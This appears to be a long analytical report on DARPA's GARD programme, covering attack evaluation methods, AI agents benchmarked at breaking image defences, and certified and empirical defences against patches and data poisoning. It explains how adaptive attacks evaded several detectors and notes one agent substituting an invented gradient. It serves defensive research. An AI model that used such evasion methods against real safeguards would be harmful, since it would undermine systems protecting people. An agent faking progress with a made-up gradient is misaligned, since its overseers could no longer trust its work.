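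If the undefended model's accuracy in this case had dropped from 90% to zero under attack, GARD's DFOM score would have fallen from 0.67, more than twice the Phase 1 target, to about 0.01. An evaluator who reused the developers' code would have repeated the error.

Another evaluation used an attack that ignored the detector it was meant to evade. That attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. A new attack, designed to fool the classifier while matching the internal responses that a natural image produces, scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

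The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack itself worked, but the developers had set it to move away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so if the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. In the other, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

Passing the check is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and failing it does not prove that the defence is weak. Even so, GARD's evaluators could have used a check of this kind, which requires no new attack, to see whether a high DFOM deserved any trust. But it appeared in June 2022, when GARD was already scheduled to be in Phase 3.

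### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Writing an attack for every defence takes skill and time, so researchers have long wanted a test that anyone could run. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which describes an early library of attacks, assured users that high accuracy on a benchmark would mean a robust model. The audits show why this was too optimistic. Croce and Hein claimed less for their own test, AutoAttack, which they described as a minimum for any new defence.

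AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and may query the model 5,000 times.

Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far. It also halves the step size if the best result has stopped improving. Developers can therefore no longer weaken the attack, accidentally or deliberately, by choosing a bad step size.

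In a comparison on 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Average accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent was 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.5% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD with DLR reduced it to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers presented at leading conferences, without adjusting the attacks to any of the defences. Accuracy was lower than the paper reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

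Testing with a variety of attacks is important because one may work where another fails. For one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues re-examined, accuracy was 32% under the developers' attack, 8% under Auto-PGD, and less than 1% under FAB.

AutoAttack still cannot replace an adaptive attack. Three of its four attacks need a usable gradient. Unless someone modifies it, it does not identify the step in a defence that makes the gradient unusable, or average over the defence's random choices. Developers also know which attacks it contains and can keep adjusting a defence until it passes. Zimmermann and colleagues found that attacks from AutoAttack had broken two of the thirteen defences they examined but failed the planted-example test, so stronger attacks on those two defences probably exist.

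*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of that model's accuracy under attack, which may come from a stronger attack.

The quality of the attack software also matters. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that only a few outperformed all the rest. They recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. DARPA's rule that GARD use published attacks still allowed many weak ones.

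Fixed tests also often overstate how well safeguards for language-model agents work, although *AutoDojo* (2026) found that some hold up.

### Can AI agents write the attacks?

The researchers who audited defences in 2020 concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Researchers have since tried to automate them with language models. In 2023, Carlini used a language model as an assistant to break an image defence called AI-Guardian. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether an AI agent could break defences without help.

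Their benchmark has 75 defences for image classifiers. The easier group is 24 defences from Google's Self-Study repository, one of the tools that DARPA released with GARD. Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published the repository in 2020 as a course in evaluating robustness. Its defences are ideas from the literature, rewritten to be as short and easy to analyse as possible so that students can concentrate on finding the weakness.

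The other 51 use code that researchers released with their papers or that others wrote to reproduce them. The team started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of that code still would not run after several hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions, so the team could use only 46 papers. Anyone auditing an old defence has the same difficulty, which is a good argument for Armory's containers.

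An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It has to alter the images within a fixed budget, 8 brightness steps out of 255 for most datasets, and it breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half of what it was on the original images. The researchers had the agent work through the attack in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on the real-world code in their first experiments, got this far:

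| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it possible to calculate a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack that works | 13 |
| Extend it to a multi-step attack that works | 11 |

More than half of the defences stopped the agent before it attempted an attack, so its failures are little evidence of whether those defences are robust. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When the agent did compute a gradient, it often failed for the same reasons human evaluators do. In one case it replaced a troublesome step with an invented gradient unrelated to the image's weaknesses.

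In July 2025 Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*:

| Agent | Self-Study defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models did almost equally well on the practice defences, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. So practice defences are a poor measure of an agent's ability to evaluate real ones, and the same may be true for people who learn from practice defences.

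These scores come from mid-2025 models and probably understate what current models can do. They already weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, though the models might have seen published, successful attacks on some of the defences in training. Giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not help it much, however. The first experiments cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a programme like GARD could now afford to try an agent on every submission before a person looked at it, although a failed attack would still not be evidence that the defence was robust.

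### Did the auditors choose easy targets?

Attackers who fail to break a defence usually have nothing to publish, so the audits could make the field look worse than it is.

The study by Zimmermann and colleagues shows how well their test recognises bad evaluations. It cannot show how common bad evaluations are or how often defences fail, because eleven of its thirteen defences had already been broken before the study began. At least five of the thirteen also appear in the 2020 audit, and Carlini was an author of all four audits, so the audits are less independent than they look.

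The objection is weaker against the other three audits. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers on detection to appear. The 2018 audit covered every defence that met its criteria at one conference. For the 2020 audit, the researchers chose defences that each illustrated a distinct idea and had been accepted at a leading conference, so peer reviewers had considered them sound. They reported the results for every defence they initially selected.

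Choosing one defence per idea does affect the results, though. Researchers have published dozens of variants of adversarial training, and an audit of distinct ideas counts them once or not at all. The results show that most new ideas failed, not that most published models were worthless. Croce and Hein, who had no part in the four audits, tested a broader collection. Roughly three quarters of the models they tested lost ten points or less, although nearly all had been overrated to some extent.

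Defences kept failing after 2020. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. These defences included nine, examined in 2022, that adjust themselves while in use, a type DARPA had hoped for in Phase 3.

Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, among empirical defences, only adversarial training and its variants had "stood the test of time". One reason it has lasted is that it does not depend on hiding anything from the attacker. Madry and colleagues also checked their version of adversarial training for all five signs of gradient masking.

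But a defence can survive without being very strong. The Madry defence's 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 means an attacker could fool the model on more than half of the images. In 2022, certified defences were still less robust than adversarial training, although no new attack can break them within their stated limit.

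## What defences did GARD's research teams build, and how well did they hold up?

GARD funded both certified and empirical defences. The papers on derandomised smoothing, Segment and Complete, and perceptual adversarial training acknowledge the programme by name or by its solicitation number, HR001119S0026. Researchers at the University of Maryland worked on all three. It is unconfirmed whether GARD funded two other defences discussed here. Deep Partition Aggregation applies the idea behind derandomised smoothing to poisoned data. The other, a honeypot defence, is included because an outside expert attacked it.

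### Derandomised smoothing: outvoting a patch

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) built a certified defence on the fact that a patch changes only one small region of an image. A neural network classifies many narrow strips of the image separately, and each strip votes for a label. The patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches, so a label with a large enough lead wins whatever the patch looks like.

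The method adapts randomised smoothing, in which a model classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. An earlier version kept a few scattered pixels in each copy and blanked the rest. This works poorly against a patch because scattered pixels are more likely to include part of it than a block of neighbouring pixels is. If an image is 8 by 8 pixels and the patch is 3 by 3, four random pixels have a 46% chance of including part of the patch, compared with 25% for a 2 by 2 block. Neighbouring pixels also give the model more information about what is in the picture.

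Vertical bands worked best. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels wide, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep a band 4 pixels wide and replace all other pixels with a "null" value that no real colour has.
2. Ask a network trained on such bands which labels it supports. It may support several, or abstain if it sees nothing useful.
3. Repeat this for all 32 starting positions, letting the band wrap around at the edge of the image.
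4. Return the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

There are too many combinations of scattered pixels to try them all. On MNIST, the best version of the older method kept 45 of 784 pixels, which gives about 4 × 10⁷³ possible selections. Researchers had to sample these at random, so the guarantee held only with high probability. With 32 bands, the defender can try every one instead of sampling, which makes the method "derandomised" and the guarantee certain.

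### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose the attacker may place a patch 5 pixels wide anywhere in the image. If it covers columns 10 to 14, it touches every band that starts in columns 7 to 14, which is 8 bands. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 bands of width s:

5 + 4 − 1 = 8

In the worst case, each of these 8 bands switches a vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. Together they can reduce it by 16, so a lead of more than 16 is safe.

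| Votes for leader and runner-up | Lead | Worst case after the attack | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 7 | 18 | 17 and 15 | Yes |
| 24 and 8 | 16 | 16 and 16 | Only if the leader wins ties |
| 22 and 10 | 12 | 14 and 18 | No |

The calculation does not depend on how the attacker designs the patch, so an adaptive attack cannot invalidate it. But an image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. With votes of 22 and 10, the attacker would have to change at least six bands, and there may be no patch that can.

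Abstaining helps because the network would otherwise have to guess when a band contains no useful information. If the leading label gets 20 votes and the runner-up gets 2, with 10 abstentions, the lead is 18, which is safe. If the network had guessed the runner-up for all 10 of those bands, the lead would have been only 8. Letting the network abstain or support several labels raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53% on MNIST's handwritten digits, where many bands are completely black, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

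Wider bands contain more of the picture, but a patch touches more of them. On MNIST, bands 2 pixels wide gave 97% accuracy on clean images and 53% certified accuracy. Widening the bands to 9 pixels raised clean accuracy to 99% but lowered certified accuracy to 8%.

### Results of derandomised smoothing

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which it can also prove that no patch of the given size would change the answer. Levine and Feizi compared their results with the first certified defence against patches, by Chiang and colleagues:

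| Data and patch size | Chiang and colleagues: clean | Certified | Levine and Feizi: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 47.8% | 30.3% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | Not available | Not available | 44.6% | 13.9% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is large, and training took 2.5 hours on one graphics processor instead of 15.4. But on ImageNet, whose photographs are closer to what a real camera records, the model misclassified more than half of the images even without an attack.

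Levine and Feizi also attacked the CIFAR-10 model. The votes have no usable gradient, so the attack used the network's smoother probabilities instead, taking 150 steps from each of 80 random starting points. Accuracy stayed above the certified level, as the certificate guarantees. They then tried small changes to every pixel, which affect all the bands at once. The certificate does not cover this attack, and the defended model was somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended one.

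Other researchers have since improved the method. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the original version takes a lot of computation to classify an image, but combining it with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, makes it faster and more robust without a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

### Deep Partition Aggregation: outvoting poisoned data

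The same voting argument works for training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Adding or removing a training example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

A simple formula called a hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, the developers added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. The assignment must depend only on the example itself. If they had assigned the images in order, one extra image would have moved all the later ones to different parts and could have affected every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sorted the images in each part and fixed the random starting values.

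Suppose 100 models vote on a test image, with 70 votes for the leading label, 29 for the runner-up and one for another label. If 20 votes switch from the leader to the runner-up, the leader still wins 50 to 49. The certificate therefore covers 20 added or removed training images, whatever they contain. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one image and adds another, so the certificate covers only 10 altered images.

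For at least half of the test images, the defence guaranteed the prediction against this many changes to the training set:

| Data | Images added or removed | Labels changed, using a special version |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The special version applies only if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be split into separate parts.

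The difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from how much data a model needs. To withstand 500 changes, a label needs a lead of about 1,000 votes, so there must be at least 1,000 models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which leaves no more than about 60 for each model. Sixty images are enough to learn to recognise handwritten digits reasonably well, but not animals and vehicles in photographs.

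The guarantee for traffic signs is small compared with the attacks GARD itself tested. In Armory's poisoning test on traffic signs, the attacker could alter between 1% and 30% of the images in one class. In a class of about 1,000 images, as in the German collection, that is 10 to 300 images. A certificate for 20 additions or removals covers 10 altered images, the bottom of that range, because each alteration counts as one removal and one addition.

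*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that aggregation defences also protect against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the model without poisoned training data. The certificate applies to any image the models vote on, including one with a trigger. But a sticker or coloured square may cause some of the models to misclassify the image on its own, so the correct answer leads by fewer votes even before any data is poisoned.

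### Segment and Complete: covering the patch

Voting over bands works for a classifier, which assigns one label to the whole image. An object detector can report many objects and uses their surroundings as evidence, so a patch in one corner can make it miss an object in another. *Segment and Complete* finds the patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the detector, which needs no retraining.

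One of the defence's two parts is a neural network called a segmenter, which marks the pixels it classifies as part of a patch. Jiang Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Maryland first trained it on 50,000 images with patches designed to fool the object detector. They then used adversarial training, with patches designed to fool the segmenter itself.

An attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of the patch. The next step, shape completion, therefore finds every square that roughly matches the marked pixels and masks it in full. If the patch is 100 by 100 pixels (10,000 in all) and the defence tolerates errors of 10%, the completed mask is certain to cover the whole patch as long as the segmenter gets no more than 1,000 pixels wrong.

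This guarantee doesn't make Segment and Complete a certified defence, because there is only empirical evidence, not proof, that the segmenter will stay within the tolerated error under attack.

The table shows average precision on COCO's everyday photographs, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels:

| Defence | No attack | Attack on the detector alone | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
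| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing (a blur) | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression, a common baseline in Armory, seemed to restore most of the lost precision until the attack was adapted to it. Segment and Complete lost only one point under the adaptive attack. On xView's satellite images, using the detector supplied with Armory, its average precision was 27.2 without an attack and 22.1 under an adaptive one, compared with 5.3 for the undefended detector.

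Most of the protection came from training the segmenter on attacks against itself. With neither that training nor shape completion, the defence scored 18.7 on COCO, about the same as the alternatives. The training raised the score to 40.5, and shape completion then added another 3.5 points. This fits the wider pattern of adversarial training holding up where more inventive defences fail.

Adversarial training of the whole detector may have done badly partly because it was so slow. One pass through COCO took 32 hours on ten graphics processors, so Liu and colleagues stopped after ten passes. They acknowledged that longer training might have made the detector more competitive.

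The researchers tested the defence more thoroughly than many developers do. Although they had trained it only on square patches, it remained robust against round, rectangular and elliptical ones, and against two attack programs they had not used in training. It was weaker against fainter patches, which are harder to find. They also tried three ways to calculate a gradient through the shape-completion step, which contains several yes-or-no decisions. For the main results, they used the simplest approximation, which produced the strongest attack.

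However, the developers' three attacks all relied on approximate gradients, so if the approximation is poor, all three could miss the same weakness. Testing the attacks on a planted adversarial example, as Zimmermann and colleagues later proposed, would help to check this, as would running an attack that uses only the detector's outputs. The 44.0 is therefore an upper limit based on the developers' own attacks, and other attacks might lower it.

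The result on printed patches is weaker still. On APRICOT's photographs, the defence reduced the share of patches that caused a false detection of their target object from 7.97% to 2.17%. The test used only 138 photographs, so this is a fall from 11 to 3. The segmenter had also been trained on other photographs from the same collection.

### Perceptual adversarial training: defending against unfamiliar changes

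A model adversarially trained to withstand faint noise may still fail if an attacker slightly warps the image or shifts its colours. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to cover all such attacks at once by training against any change people would not notice.

This requires a measure of what people notice. They used one called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. If φ(x) is the list of responses inside the network, adjusted for the size of each layer, the distance between two images is

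d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

To check the measure, they showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack. The average distance for each attack correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference (0.94 for the best network).

Training then follows the usual recipe, except that the attacker looks for the most damaging image x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Finding that image is harder than with an ordinary budget, because the limit itself depends on a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues developed a new attack that maximises

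L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The team's Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) combines a loss L, which rises as the model f gets closer to a wrong answer, with a penalty that is zero while the image stays within the limit ε and grows beyond it. The attack adjusts the penalty's weight λ until it finds an image within the limit that fools the model. The team used a faster version for training.

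They tested the models on four familiar attacks: faint noise on every pixel, a limit on the total change, warping, and recolouring. An image counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all four. For CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean images | Faint noise | All four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, faint noise only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
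| Adversarial, on the worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, distance from the model itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, distance from a separate network | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training did slightly better than training on all four attacks, although it used none of them and took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the better version of perceptual training was 32.5% accurate under five attacks combined, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative.

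But this breadth reduced accuracy against faint noise, where the perceptually trained models scored about 20 points lower than a model trained for faint noise alone. Under LPA, the most robust model's accuracy fell to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. LPA matters most here because it searches for exactly the changes that the training was supposed to cover, so the defence largely failed at its main aim even though it improved robustness to several narrower attacks.

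Laidlaw and colleagues found this themselves, but they had to invent attacks to do so, which DARPA's rule on published attacks seemed to forbid. Either DARPA interpreted the rule loosely or the rule did not apply to work that also had other funding, as theirs did. In practice, building defences was hard to separate from attacking them. *Segment and Complete* also needed new attacks on its own segmenter, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which presents an attack method, also acknowledges support under the solicitation's number.

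The GARD award behind *Segment and Complete* also helped to pay for *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021), a paper on broader adversarial training.

### Honeypots: what an outside attack found

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), by Shawn Shan and colleagues, describes a detector for adversarial images. The developers plant a backdoor, called a trapdoor, in the network for every label. An attack program that follows the gradient towards a wrong label tends to find the trapdoor first, because it is the easiest route. The resulting image causes a recognisable pattern of activity inside the network, and the detector rejects any image whose pattern is too similar to the trapdoor's.

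In initial tests, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images from six standard attacks on four datasets, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on clean images by at most about one percentage point.

The developers then gave Nicholas Carlini early access to the code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports his results as an AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The developers had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which was allowed changes 6.3 times as large.

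Carlini first used a single formula to fool the classifier and avoid the trapdoor's pattern, which reduced the AUC to 0.46. The developers had tried the same formula without success, and he could not explain why it had failed for them.

He then had the attack pursue one goal at a time. While the classifier was still right, the attack pushed towards a wrong label, but only in directions that did not make the image look more suspicious. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack worked only on avoiding detection. The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning that the detector rated nearly all the adversarial images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. When set to allow false alarms on 10% of ordinary images, it caught none of the adversarial ones. The work took two and a half hours.

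Keeping the trapdoor's pattern secret did not help either. Ordinary attacks fall into the trap, so an attacker can run such an attack on many images and average the results to estimate the pattern.

In response, Shan and colleagues revised the detector to check a small, changing random selection of the network's internal values, unknown to the attacker. In their test on MNIST, one of Carlini's attacks evaded the basic detector nearly 90% of the time, and about 40% of the time when the detector checked a random 5% of the values. Carlini did not analyse the revised defence and called its robustness an open question. Attacks that average over random choices have often broken randomised defences, so the improvement needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

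### Coherence and sound

The five defences above were all tested on still images, although DARPA required its defence teams to work on audio or video too. Intel and Georgia Tech also planned to apply their coherence checks to video. For example, a car that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next is probably not real.

Intel announced the plan at the start of the work, before it had any results. The idea is plausible, but an attacker who knows about the check can design a patch that produces the same false object in every frame. Printed patches make this easier because their pattern already stays the same from frame to frame. Intel's *Security in AI* demonstrates simulation tools that also came out of the programme, which developers can use to test a model before using it where safety matters.

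Audio researchers had less earlier work to build on. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) tests several white-box attacks and countermeasures, and reports that nobody had extensively studied speaker-recognition models under attack. It is unconfirmed whether GARD funded this work.

### How the certified and empirical results compare

Two results on ImageNet show why certified accuracy is stronger evidence than accuracy measured under a particular attack. Local gradients smoothing, an empirical defence that also appears in the COCO table, was once the leading practical defence against patches. Chiang and colleagues attacked it with patches of 42 by 42 pixels and reduced its accuracy to 14%. Derandomised smoothing has a certified accuracy of 13.9% against patches of that size. This is a guaranteed minimum for any such patch, whereas a better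 attack could reduce the 14% further.

A model's owner might still prefer the empirical defence, which was 71% accurate on clean images, compared with 44.6% for the certified one. If attacks are rare, the extra accuracy could matter more than the certified defence's guarantee.

Among these defences, those that lost the least accuracy also had the weakest evidence of robustness. Segment and Complete did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and the honeypots reduced it by only about a point, but an outsider broke the honeypots in an afternoon. Perceptual training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 to 23 points. Derandomised smoothing was 83.8% accurate on the same dataset, roughly 11 points below the ordinary model in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, although the two networks were not identical. Five defences are too few to establish a rule, but a defence that appears to lose no accuracy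 should be tested against attacks with particular care.

A guarantee is also useful only against the attacks it covers. Segment and Complete protects object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle or drone would use than a classifier of small photographs. Derandomised smoothing covers any pattern within the patch, but the defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and a real attacker can print a larger one. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises derandomised smoothing for relying on such assumptions, and notes that disturbances in medical images, for example, can be irregular or spread over several regions.

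The guarantee worked out above is sensitive to the number of patches. Two separate patches, each 5 pixels wide, could affect 16 of the 32 bands. A label would then be safe only if it received all 32 votes and ties were broken in its favour. The height of a patch does not affect the guarantee. A strip 5 pixels wide running from the top of the image to the bottom affects the same 8 bands as the 5 by 5 square in the results, so the guarantee also covers some attacks much larger than that square.

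People can also misread a certificate. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which changes an image by more than the certified limit but in ways that are still hard to see. The model then gives a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The certificate guarantees only that small further changes will not alter the answer, so a user who takes it to mean that the answer is correct will be misled.

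### When robustness is out of reach

DARPA wanted theorists to find out which situations were defensible. The voting defences give a partial answer because the limits of their guarantees can be calculated. With 32 bands, each 4 pixels wide, a label can lead by at most 32 votes. A patch 13 pixels wide touches 16 bands and can remove a lead of 32. This version of the method therefore can't certify any image against a wider patch, however good the network is, though another defence might do better.

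*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on every possible defence against poisoning. If a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate in a training set of N is at most proportional to N / n. It is unconfirmed whether GARD funded this work, but it is the kind of "performance bound" that DARPA had asked for.

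Deep Partition Aggregation shows where the ratio comes from. If a model needs 1,000 photographs to become accurate and the training set has 50,000, the developers can train at most 50 such models on separate photographs. Even if all 50 agree, an attacker who changes 25 of their votes can produce a tie, so the defence can tolerate about 25 poisoned images. If the conjecture is true and the models already learn from as few examples as possible, no other defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

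Defences can still improve somewhat before reaching that limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each training example in several models, in a carefully chosen arrangement. But the conjecture implies that large gains would have to come from models that learn from less data, not from better voting methods. Because the conjecture is unproven, it does not yet establish that any particular system is indefensible.

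Smoothing with random noise also gives weaker guarantees as the number of values in the input grows. Levine and Feizi point to an attempt to apply it to an entire training set of 13,007 images of handwritten digits. The largest certified change was equivalent to 2 pixels in total across all the images.

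## Were the targets met, and did robustness improve while GARD ran?

There is no known public record of whether any GARD team met any of DARPA's targets. Officials have praised the programme's defences without giving scores. However, the testbed's developers, GARD's researchers and the maintainers of an outside leaderboard all published accuracies that can be put into DARPA's formulas, so a partial answer is possible.

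### What officials have said

Matt Turek made the strongest public claim for GARD on 27 March 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that GARD "has built state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise, and that researchers at Google had helped to create some of the new algorithms (CSIS transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He did not mention a score, target or phase when he spoke about GARD.

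A defence is state of the art if it beats the others available at the time. In DARPA's terms, it has a DIBD above 1 when the baseline is the best existing defence. DARPA's solicitation called beating the baseline "the ultimate goal of defenses", so Turek's claim is relevant to the programme's aims. But being state of the art is a much weaker requirement than meeting the targets. If the best existing defence restores 10% of the lost accuracy and a new one restores 15%, the new one is state of the art, with a DIBD of 1.5, but its DFOM of 0.15 is only half of what Phase 1 required.

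The Pentagon was more cautious in its budget documents than Turek was. In a passage that DefenseScoop quoted in 2024, it described existing defences as "brittle" and GARD as still "developing techniques" to overcome their limitations. The passage describes the programme's purpose and doesn't show what it had achieved.

Bruce Draper told the Open Source Initiative that cyber defence had never had a "silver bullet" and that he did not expect one for AI. His view is compatible with Turek's, since an attack published one year can defeat the best defence of the year before. A score such as a DFOM of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a list of the attacks used.

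DARPA probably has the scores. The solicitation required the evaluation contractor to deliver its test results, and DARPA expected the defence teams to submit "results of tests and competitions" and a quarterly technical report. Some scores may appear in the budget justification books for fiscal 2021 to 2025, or in final reports at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research archive, but this is unconfirmed.

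Missing scores are not evidence that the teams failed, but outsiders cannot judge the programme against the targets DARPA fixed in advance unless somebody publishes the results. To know what the team had accomplished, readers would need the four accuracies, the attack, the baseline and the number of test inputs, not just an announcement that "Phase 2 was met".

### How hard Armory's tests were

Armory's developers published results for undefended models and for models with a simple baseline defence, usually compression. These tables give N, P and B but not M, because they contain no defence from a GARD team, so nobody can calculate a team's DFOM or DIBD from them. The tables are enough to calculate the baseline's own DFOM, (B − P) / (N − P), which shows how much of the damage a team could have repaired just by compressing the input.

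The table gives some of the later results. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | N | P | B | Baseline's DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in satellite images, patch of 75 × 75 pixels | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Objects in streets, colour only, weaker patch attack | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.14 |
| Objects in streets, colour and depth, weaker patch attack | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
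| Objects in streets, colour and depth, stronger patch attack | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Tracking one pedestrian in video | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Tracking several pedestrians in video | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.00 |
| Speech, loudest permitted noise | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Speech, faintest noise tested | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The scores measure different things. Armory reports average precision for satellite images and streets. For tracking one pedestrian, the score in Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* is the average overlap between the predicted box and the true one. For tracking several, the score in Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* combines how well the model finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart. The speech rows come from the test in which the attacker tries to reverse the meaning of a sentence. Armory counts the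 transcripts that still follow from what the speaker said.

In a few tests, compression did more harm than the attack. In the colour-only street test, the patch lowered the detector's precision by 7 points, and compression lowered it by another 8. When the model also had depth data, compression reversed nearly all the damage from the same attack. These tests used only 20 images each, so small differences may be due to chance.

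These tables include values for N, P and B for 53 evasion tests, counting only the later figures where the developers published two editions. Compression raised the score under attack in 27 tests, left it unchanged in 9 and lowered it in 17. The DIBD is therefore undefined or has the wrong sign in almost half of the tests.

No defence could have met the Phase 3 target for sound and video, a DIBD above 100, in any of these tests. In the 18 tests where compression helped, a defence that completely undid the attack would have scored at most 94, in the speech test with the loudest noise. In the others, a helpful defence would have had a negative DIBD or no DIBD at all. The evaluators may have used different baselines for their formal scores. If they used the published ones, no team could have met the target.

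The image tests were easier. Compression helped in nine of them, and in five of those nine a perfect defence would have exceeded the Phase 3 target of 3.

One of the most damaging patch attacks has no baseline result. It reduced a colour-only detector's average precision from 0.65 to 0.05 on simulated streets seen from above. Armory's developers gave no figure for the defended detector because their version of JPEG compression was not fully differentiable and the attack needed a gradient. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a method for handling such steps, had been public since 2018. Without the baseline result B, evaluators could calculate a DFOM for this attack but not a DIBD. They did have a baseline result for the same detector against a weaker attack, but compression lowered precision from 0.43 to 0.40 in that test, so the DIBD would have been negative.

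Attacks also often succeeded on the photographs with green screens. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks made the detector report the attacker's chosen object in 99% of tests, with or without compression. The weaker attack succeeded in 56% of tests without compression and 61% with it.

So compression left a lot of damage that a better defence could have repaired, and a high DFOM on these tests would have been meaningful. Armory's tables show the results the teams had to beat, but not whether the teams beat them.

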